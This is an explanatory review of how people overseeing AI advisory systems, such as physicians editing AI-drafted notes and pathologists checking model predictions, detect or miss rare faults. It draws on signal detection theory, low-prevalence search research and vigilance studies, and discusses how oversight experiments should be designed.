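# Human oversight of AI advisory systems: detecting and diagnosing rare faults in automated advice

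## What must a person do to catch a fault in machine advice?

In human oversight of an AI advisory system, a machine recommends a judgement or an action and a person accepts or rejects it. For example, a radiologist may receive a flag on a brain scan, or a clinician may receive a drafted reply to a patient's question. The machine is usually right, and the person is there mainly to catch its occasional errors. Some laws now require this oversight for high-risk uses of AI. In 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warned that merely adding a human to a decision process does not ensure better outcomes and is unlikely to prevent harmful ones. Catching a wrong recommendation takes several steps, and any of them can fail.

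### An example from an emergency department

Emergency physicians write a discharge note for each patient they send home, recording what the staff found and did. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports a study at a large hospital in Seoul in which a language model drafted these notes for 50 past cases. Six physicians then edited every draft in a simulated record system. One draft described a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the physicians deleted the statement, but the sixth, the least experienced, left it in.

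A single invented statement is too little to yield a detection rate. The set-up also differed from ordinary work. These physicians had not treated the patients, which makes an invented splint harder to recognise. But they had already seen the records, which makes it easier, because each of them had written notes for the same 50 cases by hand, with only an hour's break before the editing began.

When an AI system drafts a clinical note for a physician to sign, the draft is in effect advice to sign it. A fault is a defect in the system's data, reasoning or assumptions that makes its advice wrong. If the physician notices that the note mentions a splint but the order list contains none, she has detected that something is wrong. To diagnose the fault, she would have to find out where the splint came from, which might be a line from another patient's chart or a model that has learned to associate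 splints with injured wrists.

### From looking to acting

The overseer has to look at the evidence, notice a discrepancy, find its source, decide what to do, and act in time to make a difference. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a control loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and then watch the effect. In one of its examples, a radiologist checks software that looks for bleeding in head scans. She notices a false flag, judges that it endangers the patient, overrides it and changes the report. Working more slowly on the same system, a safety officer reviews the pattern of errors over time, and a committee may restrict the tool to certain patients.

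On this account, monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervention requires that the overseer have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and that a workable action still be possible in the time left. Separating these conditions is more useful than blaming inattention in general, because each failure has a different remedy. For example, telling physicians to concentrate does not solve the problem of an order list that is three screens away from the draft.

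Gaube and colleagues do not treat diagnosis as a separate step. They use "interpretation" to mean judging how likely and how severe a problem is, which is often enough to justify an override. Diagnosis helps the overseer decide what to do next. If the splint came from another patient's chart, the rest of the note is suspect and the other patient's note may be wrong too. If the model made it up, deleting one sentence may be enough.

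A person can diagnose a fault and still accept the advice, perhaps because she thinks the error is harmless or lacks the authority to override the system. She may also accept the advice just to get past it. For example, an air traffic controller's software might give her manual control of an aircraft only after she responds to its suggestion. She may press "accept" to get control, then direct the aircraft her own way.

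The opposite mismatch is rejecting faulty advice for the wrong reason. For example, a clinician might discard a drafted reply because it is long-winded, without noticing that it also relies on the wrong guideline. Anyone counting rejections would credit her with catching the fault.

A person's rejection of machine advice reveals little about whether the advice was faulty. Clinicians in Stanford's health system, for example, receive AI drafts of replies to patients' messages. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, examined 1,570 drafts, of which clinicians had used 132. An AI checker found at least one error in 307. Even if clinicians discarded all 307, they also discarded 1,131 drafts in which the checker found no errors. The checker misses some errors. In a subset of 100 messages, it found errors in 36, while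 a physician found errors in 57. Missed errors are still unlikely to explain most of the discards. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports low uptake in pilot programmes generally. Length may be one reason, since the drafts tended to be longer than replies that clinicians wrote themselves.

### Four outcomes, and two ways to differ

Setting aside what the person understood, a decision about a piece of advice can turn out in four ways.

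| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| **Advice is wrong** | Missed fault | Correct rejection |

The invented splint produced five correct rejections and one missed fault, if deleting a statement counts as rejecting it. These terms vary across the original studies. Many researchers use "hit" for accepting correct advice. Others treat the fault as the signal to find, so a "hit" means rejecting wrong advice, and a "correct rejection" means accepting sound advice rather than rejecting wrong advice, as it does here.

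False rejections are easy to overlook because an overseer who objects looks diligent. In Seoul, independent physicians rated the unedited drafts slightly higher for correctness than the edited notes (4.45 against 4.38 out of 5), so some of the editing may have damaged good text. I would not put much weight on this difference, because the raters agreed poorly about correctness and it was no longer significant when Song and colleagues used only the first evaluation of each case.

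Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task. Signal detection theory is a psychological account of decisions on noisy evidence. Some sound drafts look odd and some faulty ones look fine, so the overseer gathers cues until they seem strong enough to warrant stepping in. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people checking AI outputs and separate two things that a simple score mixes together. Sensitivity is how well a person tells wrong advice from right advice. The criterion is how much evidence of a fault the person needs before rejecting. (Medical papers also use "sensitivity" for the share of real cases that a test finds, which is a different quantity.)

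Suppose one reviewer rejects 84% of wrong drafts and 16% of right ones, while a colleague rejects 98% of wrong drafts and 50% of right ones. The colleague misses far fewer faults, but on the theory's simplest assumptions the two are equally good at telling wrong drafts from right ones. To both of them, wrong drafts look on average about two standard deviations more suspicious than right ones, and the colleague objects on weaker evidence. A test of overseers therefore has to include sound advice as well as faulty advice, because someone who rejects everything would get a perfect score on faulty drafts alone.

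The third quantity, the fault rate, is the share of all advice that is wrong. If only invented statements count as faults, the rate in Seoul was one draft in 50, or 2%, and a physician who signed all 50 unread would have been right 49 times. When faults are rare, a high percentage of correct decisions is therefore poor evidence of vigilance. The fault rate also affects where people set their criterion.

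Any such count requires a standard for what is wrong. The audit in Seoul found six omissions besides the invented splint, and counting them as faults would raise the rate to as much as 14%. But when Song and colleagues checked the 36 handwritten notes for those six cases, 21 lacked the same item. They took this as a sign that the missing details were not critical to safety. Langer and colleagues describe the same difficulty with unfair outputs, because someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can detect a breach.

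The approach predates current AI. *Systems with Human Monitors* modelled a person and an automated alarm as two observers of noisy, partly overlapping information. It found that the alarm setting that was best for the machine alone was not best for the pair.

### Where the fault lies

Some faults lie in the input data. For example, the system may have used another patient's test results or an out-of-date report of an aircraft's position. Its advice may follow logically from that data, so rereading the advice will not help much. A person can catch the fault by checking the data against an independent source, such as the patient, the original chart or a second sensor.

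In other cases the data are right but the reasoning is wrong. For example, a drafted reply may apply an incorrect guideline or fail to tell a patient with alarming symptoms to seek urgent care. To catch such a fault, the overseer must have the correct rule, work through the case herself, or see enough of the intermediate steps to find the bad one.

Advice can also be faulty because an assumption built into the system does not hold in the situation at hand, even though the data are accurate and the advice would be sound elsewhere. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery, partly by editing AI drafts. The drafts were generally accurate, and adapting generic answers to local practice and patients' expectations was a dominant form of editing. At Stanford, the reviewing physician flagged many more breaches of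 local workflow than the AI checker did. Chen and colleagues point out that some of these workflows are not written down even inside the institution. To catch this kind of fault, an overseer therefore often has to rely on her own knowledge of the local situation and of the conditions the system was built for.

Chen and colleagues expected clinicians to reject drafts with obvious flaws but miss subtler clinical errors. Their comparison of used and discarded drafts tentatively supports this. Wrong patient data were 2.4 percentage points less common in the drafts clinicians used than in those they discarded, and wrong names in the greeting were 2.3 points less common. Incorrect guidelines were 0.9 points more common in the used drafts, and missed escalations of care were 1.1 points more common. These differences are only suggestive, because one percentage point of the 132 used drafts is little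 more than a single draft, and the AI checker assigned the error labels.

Omissions can arise from any of these kinds of fault. A missing warning may come from missing data, bad reasoning or an assumption about who will read the message. *For the record*, a review of AI-generated clinical notes, points to the difficulty they share, which is that the reader has to notice what is absent when everything on the page may be correct. To catch an omission, the overseer needs an idea of what the text should contain before she reads it.

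### Over-reliance and under-use

Nobody can tell from the finished note why the sixth physician left the splint in. The physician may have read the sentence and believed it because it was already in the draft. That would be automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of seeking or weighing other evidence. Or the physician may have stopped reading the drafts closely, which would be complacency, the habit, across many cases, of checking an automated system less often than its risks warrant. It is also possible that the physician looked properly and found nothing in the record that settled the question, in which case the fault got through without automation bias or complacency.

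In the Seoul study, the edited notes resembled the machine's drafts more than they resembled the physicians' own handwritten notes. This does not prove bias, because a sensible editor will leave most of a draft alone when most of it is right.

Two older terms, misuse and disuse, describe reliance more broadly. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, defined misuse as overreliance on automation, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is the under-use of automation that would have helped. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, noted research showing that operators often do both. Misuse leads to missed faults, and disuse leads to false rejections or unopened advice. The 1,438 unused drafts at Stanford count as disuse only if using them would have served the clinicians or their patients better.

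### Consent and veto

Systems also differ in what happens when the person does nothing. Under a consent arrangement, the advice has no effect until someone approves it. AI-drafted replies to patients normally work this way, since a clinician has to send the message. Under a veto arrangement, the machine carries out its advice unless someone stops it, as when air traffic software turns an aircraft after thirty seconds if the controller doesn't object.

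A distracted overseer only delays advice that needs consent to take effect, but can let a fault through if advice takes effect unless vetoed. However, requiring consent means the overseer must decide on every piece of advice, nearly all of it right, and approval can become a reflex. A veto system takes less work, but the overseer must finish every step of oversight before the same deadline. Diagnosis is the easiest step to drop, because a person can veto on suspicion alone.

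Under either arrangement, a person who rejects the advice must still complete the task. A controller who refuses a suggested heading for two aircraft on converging paths still has to find another. In the Seoul study, physicians took a median of 69.5 seconds to write a note by hand and 32 seconds to edit a draft, so discarding a draft and starting again would roughly double the time.

Consent also leaves a record that someone pressed a button, though not that anyone read the text. Under veto, the lack of a response doesn't show whether the controller agreed with the advice or was busy with another aircraft.

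## How often do people miss rare faults?

Researchers have reported miss rates from about a third to more than three quarters when a machine's output is wrong. Much of that spread comes from differences in the tasks and in how the researchers defined a miss.

### One failure in a session

Psychologists have simulated rare faults with automation that fails only once. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, used a flight simulation that combined a tracking task, fuel management and engine monitoring. One group did all three tasks at once, another only monitored the engines, and the rest did a simple visual watch-keeping task. People who did all three tasks were worse at noticing the single automation failure than at noticing engine malfunctions under manual control. In a 30-minute session, more of them noticed a failure in the first ten minutes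 than in the last ten. Detection also declined in the watch-keeping group, but people who only monitored the engines did equally well early and late.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, had participants monitor for a single failure over three sessions. The participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays. Monitoring was worse when the automation was more reliable, when people had more experience with it, and when the monitoring was more demanding. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, appears to report the same two experiments, so the two should not count as independent confirmation. The 2004 paper also found that operators who reported more trust in automation monitored it less well.

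In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Foroughi and colleagues had participants monitor search feeds in which the automation made only two mistakes. In that study, 34% of participants noticed the one time it overlooked something it should have flagged, and 67% noticed the one time it flagged something it should have ignored. A false flag gives the person something to question, whereas an overlooked target leaves no mark on the screen.

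*Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) found a similar asymmetry at much higher fault rates. Its 96 participants each watched automated displays that were right 70%, 85% or 95% of the time. They failed to notice targets the automation had overlooked about 2.5 times as often as they failed to notice its false flags, and a heavier workload made them worse at noticing failures. But they did about equally well whatever the display's reliability, which seems to conflict with Bailey and Scerbo's result. The researchers suggest that people give a whole set of displays one level of trust, and eye tracking showed that participants divided their attention almost evenly among the displays. If they are right, the experiment is weak evidence about how well someone would monitor one very reliable system.

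### Physicians reviewing drafted messages

Professionals also miss faults in their own field. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts (22%) were faulty. At least 13 physicians missed each fault. On average, physicians missed two thirds of the faults, and only one physician corrected all four.

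Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four faulty drafts. One misspelled the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug, and only five of the 20 physicians flagged the error.

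Seven to nine physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 left each error in, so at least four edited the draft without removing the error.

Every physician worked from drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have overlooked the blood clot if they had written the reply themselves. It measures how often physicians missed errors in the drafts, not how much harm the drafts caused.

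### Pathologists and a model that was wrong 2.3% of the time

A trial of AI-assisted lung pathology lets us separate those two quantities. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases twice, once with the AI model's prediction displayed and once without it. Half of the pathologists started with the AI, and the two rounds were four weeks apart. Accuracy was 83.2% without the predictions and 91.7% with them.

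The displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, which is consistent with 15 cases each read by all eight pathologists. In 93 of those 120 readings (77.5%), the final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction. The same pathologists' unaided readings of these cases suggest that this figure overstates how often they followed bad advice.

| Diagnosis without AI | Matched the wrong prediction with AI | Right with AI | Wrong in another way with AI | Total |
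|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 12 | 22 | 0 | 34 |
| Wrong | 81 | 4 | 1 | 86 |
| **Total** | **93** | **26** | **1** | **120** |

On these cases the pathologists were right 28% of the time without AI and 22% of the time with it. In 81 of the 93 readings that matched the AI's wrong prediction, they had already been wrong without AI. In the other 12, the prediction may have led them to change a right answer to a wrong one. Those 12 are 35% of the 34 readings they got right unaided. Nobody read the cases a second time without AI, so some of the 12 changes may reflect ordinary inconsistency. Four readings went from wrong to right despite the wrong prediction.

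The 77.5% is the more useful figure for a hospital that wants to know what share of the model's faults will get past its pathologists. The 35% comes closer to measuring how often bad advice spoils good judgement. Reporting only one figure would make the pathologists look either more gullible or better at catching faults than they were.

Thirteen of the model's 15 wrong predictions were in the third of cases that the pathologists found hardest unaided. Guo and colleagues measured difficulty by the pathologists' unaided errors, so low unaided accuracy on those cases partly follows from that definition. All 15 were also among the 242 cases in which the model was least confident, but the pathologists did not see its confidence.

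The pathologists in the trial also rejected correct predictions. When the prediction was right, they still reached a different, wrong diagnosis in 344 of 5,144 readings (6.7%). They rejected 22.5% of wrong predictions, which accounted for only 27 of their 371 rejections. If we pool all readers and tasks and use the simplest assumptions of signal detection theory, wrong predictions looked only about 0.7 standard deviations more suspicious to them than right ones. With sensitivity this low, a greater readiness to object would have caught more wrong predictions but also led to many more false rejections.

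### Nurses and misleading risk predictions

Bad advice does more damage when people would have managed well without it. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes such a result from the developers of Joint Activity Testing, a method that measures people's performance across cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly. In their study, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive care cases and rated their concern for the patient from 1 to 10. Depending on the configuration, participants saw no AI output, a predicted chance that the patient would need emergency attention, AI annotations on the patient's vital signs, or both the prediction and the annotations.

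Participants did well if they gave emergency patients high ratings and other patients low ones. Compared with working without AI, they performed 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. Performance could fall by more than 100% because the researchers measured the change against how well people separated the two kinds of patient without AI. For example, if someone without AI rates emergencies three points higher than other cases, a 100% fall would remove that gap, and a 120% fall would leave emergencies rated 0.6 points lower than other cases.

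The algorithm struggled with some cases that the nurses found easy on their own, but participants did not reliably recognise which predictions were misleading. They lost much of their initial advantage on these cases, where oversight should in principle work well because the person knows what the machine gets wrong. The experiment does not yield a missed-fault rate, because participants did not have to accept or reject anything. Nearly all of them were students, although the developers report that years of experience do not reliably predict who recovers from AI mistakes.

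### Why the rates differ

The available miss rates do not line up with the fault rates.

| Experiment | How often the machine was wrong | What counts as a miss | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foroughi and colleagues | Two failures in all | Failing to identify an overlooked target | 66% |
| Foroughi and colleagues | Two failures in all | Failing to identify a false flag | 33% |
| Biro and colleagues | 22% of drafts | Sending a draft with the error still in it | About 67% |
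| Guo and colleagues | 2.3% of readings | Giving the same wrong diagnosis as the model | 77.5% |

With a fault rate of 22%, Biro's physicians missed faults about as often as Foroughi's participants missed targets overlooked by automation that had almost never failed. The people, materials and definitions differed along with the fault rate, so comparing these rows can't isolate the effect of rarity or show that it is harmless.

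Some of the difference depends on whether the person could have known the right answer without the machine. Most of the pathologists' misses were on slides they also misread when working alone, whereas a careful reader who knows the drug can spot a misspelled drug name. The kind of fault also matters, since a missing warning is harder to notice than an invented splint.

Another difference is whether people have other work to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people detected automation failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. When they had other tasks, after about 20 minutes they were substantially worse at detecting failures if the automation's reliability stayed constant than if it varied. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) likewise reports that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for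 attention. A test in a quiet room may therefore overestimate how well a person will detect faults when reviewing advice between phone calls.

### The first fault happens only once

Each participant can encounter an unexpected first fault only once. Foroughi and colleagues found that people who noticed a failure trusted the automation less afterwards, while those who missed it trusted it more. Either way, their trust has changed before the second fault, so they are no longer in the state the experimenter wanted to study.

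Waiting instead for faults to occur at their natural rate takes a lot of time. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 cases, a researcher needs about 100,000 decisions to observe 100 encounters with faulty advice. At 76 seconds each, the median for an assisted diagnosis in the lung trial, those decisions would take pathologists more than 2,100 hours.

Planting extra faults makes the experiment practical but gives people a reason to be suspicious. Someone who has found two errors in ten messages will probably read the eleventh more carefully than a clinician who has not seen an error for a month, so Biro's results might understate how often physicians miss faults in ordinary use. But a simulation has no real patients or consequences, so people may also take less care, and the net bias could go in either direction.

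Showing the same fault to many people is easier still, and it produces large totals. The lung trial's 120 readings with a faulty prediction came from eight pathologists reading the same 15 cases, so they carry less information than 120 readings of unrelated cases by different people. Pathologists matched the wrong prediction in 22 of 24 readings when telling two types of lung cancer apart, but in only 11 of 24 when separating primary tumours from ones that had spread from elsewhere. Each set of 24 comes from only three cases, so a single unusual slide could account for much of the difference.

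### What 20 people can show

Suppose 20 people each face one fault, and their outcomes are independent. The table gives exact 95% confidence intervals, which are the ranges of underlying miss rates reasonably compatible with each result.

| People who miss the fault | Observed miss rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% to 17% |
| 5 of 20 | 25% | 9% to 49% |
| 10 of 20 | 50% | 27% to 73% |
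| 13 of 20 | 65% | 41% to 85% |

If 13 of 20 people miss the fault, the experiment is too small to show whether most people would miss it. Even if nobody misses it, the true miss rate could still be one in six. Estimating a 65% miss rate to within about five percentage points would take roughly 350 people, each shown one fault.

A small experiment that finds "no significant difference" between two ways of presenting advice may have been too small to detect one. If 13 of 20 people miss a fault with one display and 7 of 20 miss it with another, the difference of 30 percentage points would matter a great deal in a hospital. Yet by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, a gap at least that large would occur about 11% of the time even if the displays were equally good.

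These intervals are also valid for other faults only if the tested fault is representative. Testing 350 people on the misspelled drug name would give a precise estimate for that error but very little information about the one involving blood clots. A good study therefore needs many people and many different faults, with each person seeing only one or a few of them.

### What an average can hide

Developers usually report average performance, which depends mostly on the cases where the advice is right and can hide large losses in the others. At the midpoints of the two ranges reported in the nursing results, accurate predictions improved performance by 60% and misleading ones reduced it by 108%. If 2% of predictions were misleading, the average would still be a gain of about 57%, and it would stay positive until more than a third were misleading. Real predictions lie between these extremes,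 so the figures are only illustrative, but an evaluator who saw only the 57% would not know that nurses sometimes rated emergencies as less worrying than routine cases.

The average also gives every error the same weight. In the lung trial, pathologists changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one 473 times when the model was right, and a right diagnosis to a wrong one 12 times when it was wrong. The 12 would cancel out the 473 only if each did about 40 times as much harm as an average correction did good. That seems unlikely across the whole trial, and on this evidence the pathologists were better off with the model. The ratio could be plausible in another setting, such as patient monitoring, where false reassurance about a collapsing patient may lead to a death and most correct predictions only save a nurse a little worry.

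It therefore helps to report performance separately for right and wrong advice, alongside the same people's performance without advice. For example, accuracy in separating primary from metastatic tumours rose from 79.7% to 89.3% with AI, but in the 24 readings where the AI's prediction was wrong, correct diagnoses fell from 16 to 13. Both results are useful to a department deciding whether to adopt the model, although a drop of three diagnoses is too small to estimate the harm precisely.

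### Designs for people who change

An overseer's behaviour on the first day may also differ from her behaviour after months of good advice. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this kind of change. They propose measuring four effects at any given point in time:

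- The **immediate effect** compares people who get assistance for the first time with people who have never had it.
- The **habituation effect** compares people who have had assistance all along with people who are getting it for the first time.
- The **global effect** compares people who have had assistance all along with people who have never had it. It equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect.
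- The **skilling effect** compares people who have just lost assistance with people who never had it. A negative value suggests that people have lost skill.

Suppose at the hundredth case, people who have never had assistance are right 80% of the time, first-time users 90% and long-term users 85%. The immediate effect is +10 points, habituation is −5, and the global effect is +5. Reporting only the +5 would hide the loss of half the initial benefit.

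Many trials randomize, case by case, whether to show the advice. Wang and Baiocchi show that this can give biased results. In one of their models, people become more likely to agree with the algorithm as their recent exposure to it grows. If they see its advice in half the cases, their average exposure settles at half the level it would reach in everyday use. They are therefore less likely to agree with it during the trial than they eventually will be when the hospital uses it routinely.

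Their alternative is a "stepped double wedge". Some people always have assistance and some never do. Others start at staggered times, and the rest begin with assistance and lose it at staggered times. At each point, the researcher can compare new users with experienced ones, and people who have just lost the tool with people who never used it. The algorithm also runs for unassisted people, with its recommendations recorded but hidden from them, so the researcher can identify the cases with wrong recommendations in every group and compare how people handled them with and without the advice.

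The lung trial avoided the half-exposure problem by having pathologists work whole periods either with or without AI. But those who started with AI did their unaided readings afterwards, so any effect on their skill could have carried over. Guo and colleagues found no significant difference in AI's benefit between periods (p = 0.18), and the benefit was similar in the first period alone. With eight pathologists, this is weak evidence that their skill did not change.

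To study rare faults, a researcher could combine staggered assistance with a staggered first fault. Some participants would meet their only faulty recommendation on the tenth case, others on the hundredth or thousandth. This would extend Molloy and Parasuraman's comparison of early and late failures from half an hour to weeks of ordinary work, without teaching participants to expect faults. The study would need many participants. Wang and Baiocchi illustrate their design with 20 decision-makers spread over ten schedules, which at one fault each would give an average of only two chances per schedule to observe a miss.

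## Why does rarity make faults harder to catch?

At least four processes can make people miss more faults as faults become rarer. An overseer may need stronger evidence before she objects. Her concentration may fade during long periods of checking. Experience with a reliable system may lead her to focus on other things. She may also lose track of the situation if the machine does most of the task. These processes produce different patterns in the data and need different remedies.

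### Needing more evidence

Most of the evidence on rarity comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

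Rarity affects experts too. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) studied people who read mammograms for a living. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, these readers missed 30% of cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. The difficulty of the cancers can't explain that gap, although the two settings may have differed in other ways.

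*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared people's performance when targets appeared on 1% to 30% of trials with performance when they appeared on 40% to 60%. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, showed no reliable change. The 1.8 estimate is probably too high, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, a pattern that can arise when journals favour striking results. The analysis also lacked usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

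Rarity can make people either less or more willing to report something, depending on whether they get feedback. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari and colleagues asked people whether dots ranging from purple to blue were blue, then cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10% without telling them. People who learned after each answer whether they were right became less willing to call an ambiguous dot blue, while those without feedback became more willing. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, whereas people without it notice only that they keep answering "no" and compensate by answering "yes" more often.

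In visual search, Caruso and colleagues likewise found a larger shift towards strictness when people had feedback after every trial. An overseer of AI advice rarely gets such feedback, so laboratory results may exaggerate how strict she becomes. But the feedback she does get may reveal mistaken rejections more often than missed faults. If she rejects sound advice and redoes the work, she will often reach the machine's answer and see her mistake, but she may never learn of a fault she missed.

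The rarity of each kind of fault matters as well as the overall fault rate. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* drew on millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game about baggage screening. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. An advisory system that is wrong in 2% of cases may mix up two patients' charts only once in several thousand cases. An overseer who catches the system's common errors could still often miss these mix-ups.

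### How strict should an overseer be?

Signal detection theory gives the best criterion for any fault rate. Suppose each piece of advice looks suspicious to some degree, x, which varies from case to case along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average of x is 0 for right advice and d′ for wrong advice, so d′ measures the overseer's sensitivity. She rejects the advice when x is above her criterion, λ. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, then:

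Share of faults caught = 1 − Φ(λ − d′)

Share of right advice rejected = 1 − Φ(λ)

Let p be the fault rate, M the cost of a missed fault and R the cost of a false rejection. The average cost per piece of advice is:

p × M × Φ(λ − d′) + (1 − p) × R × [1 − Φ(λ)]

At the lowest cost, a tiny change in λ makes no difference, because the extra missed faults exactly offset the false rejections avoided. Writing φ for the height of the bell curve, that happens when:

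p × M × φ(λ − d′) = (1 − p) × R × φ(λ)

The ratio φ(λ − d′) / φ(λ) equals exp(d′λ − d′²/2). Substituting this and taking logarithms gives:

Best λ = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[(1 − p)R / (pM)]

Suppose an overseer has d′ = 2, and missing a fault is as bad as rejecting correct advice. At a 50% fault rate the logarithm is zero, so the best threshold is λ = 1. She then catches 1 − Φ(−1) = 84% of faults and rejects 16% of correct advice.

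At a 1% fault rate, the logarithm is ln 99 = 4.60, so the best λ is 1 + 4.60/2 = 3.30. With the same sensitivity as before, she now catches 1 − Φ(1.30) = 10% of faults and rejects 0.05% of correct advice.

Now suppose missing a fault is 100 times as bad as rejecting correct advice. The logarithm becomes ln(99/100) = −0.01, and the best λ falls to 0.995. She again catches 84% of faults, but only about one in 20 of her rejections is right, because correct advice is so much more common than faulty advice.

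The table applies three criteria to 10,000 pieces of advice, of which 100 are wrong.

| Criterion | λ | Faults caught | Right advice rejected | Objections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best if both errors cost the same | 3.30 | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| Equal numbers of both errors | 2.46 | 32 | 68 | 32% |
| Best if a missed fault costs 100 times as much | 0.995 | 84 | 1,583 | 5% |

*False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* offers the strategy in the middle row as a likely explanation of the low-prevalence effect. People who try to make as many false alarms as misses end up with a neutral criterion when half the cases contain a target and a strict one when few do.

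These figures show that a careful overseer can miss most faults. The overseer in the top row studies every piece of advice and still misses 90 faults in 100. If both kinds of error are equally bad, she is doing the best she can. She makes 95 errors in all, while someone using the criterion in the bottom row makes about 1,600. Accepting all the advice unread would produce 100 errors, so her work prevents only five.

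If a missed fault is 100 times as harmful as a needless objection, her strict criterion is a serious mistake, and the total harm is nearly three times what it needs to be. She is weighing the two errors wrongly, and her employer may have taught her to do so by complaining about every needless objection. Even with the right criterion, she would miss 16 faults in 100. The example assumes that she knows the fault rate and that all faults are equally harmful. The second assumption is unrealistic, since one draft might misspell a medicine and another might omit a blood clot.

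### Objecting less and looking less

The calculation also assumes that the overseer looks at the evidence in every draft. Suppose she examines only 60% of the drafts, using the criterion from the bottom row of the table, and accepts the rest unread. She catches 0.6 × 84% = 51% of faults and rejects 0.6 × 16% = 10% of right advice. A colleague who examines every draft with a stricter criterion, λ = 1.98, also catches 51% of faults but rejects only 2.4% of right advice.

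The two overseers miss equally many faults, so an auditor would need their false rejections to tell them apart. If the auditor put the first overseer's totals into the formulas, he would estimate her sensitivity at 1.3, although it is 2 on the drafts she reads. Urging her to object more readily would have limited effect, because she leaves 40% of the drafts unread and so can't catch more than 60% of the faults.

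By this test, the visual search experiments point mainly to a stricter criterion, since Caruso and colleagues found no reliable loss of sensitivity. But their margin of error does not rule out a modest loss, and *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers look directly at fewer objects as targets become rarer. In radiology, studies cited in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* found that more than a third of missed cancers occur because the reader never looks at the area around the cancer.

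In a leading theory, people have two thresholds when they search, one for how much evidence they need to identify a target and one for how long they look before giving up. Rarity can affect either. In *No stone unturned*, participants rotated virtual cubes to find a letter T on one of the sides. They missed a larger share of targets when 10% of trials had one than when 50% did, even though they spent no less time on trials without a target. So giving up early can't be the whole explanation, at least when people have to handle what they are inspecting.

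Habit may also make people miss faults. Caruso and colleagues list well-practised hand movements among the other influences on the low-prevalence effect. Someone who has pressed "accept" 200 times may press it again before she has finished deciding.

### Concentration during a long watch

People may catch fewer faults at the end of a shift than at the start, even if faults are no rarer by then. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, trace the evidence back to Mackworth (1948), citing research in which people got worse at detecting infrequent, unpredictable signals the longer they spent on a task.

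Researchers disagree about what causes the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection as a monitoring task goes on. Some think sustained concentration uses up mental resources, while others think monotony leads people to withdraw their attention and respond mindlessly. In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) had 64 students inspect images of electronic parts for 50 minutes, at 20 parts a minute. One part in 20 was damaged. Half of the students pressed a key for each damaged part. The others pressed it only for good parts, a routine that other researchers had designed to encourage mindlessness.

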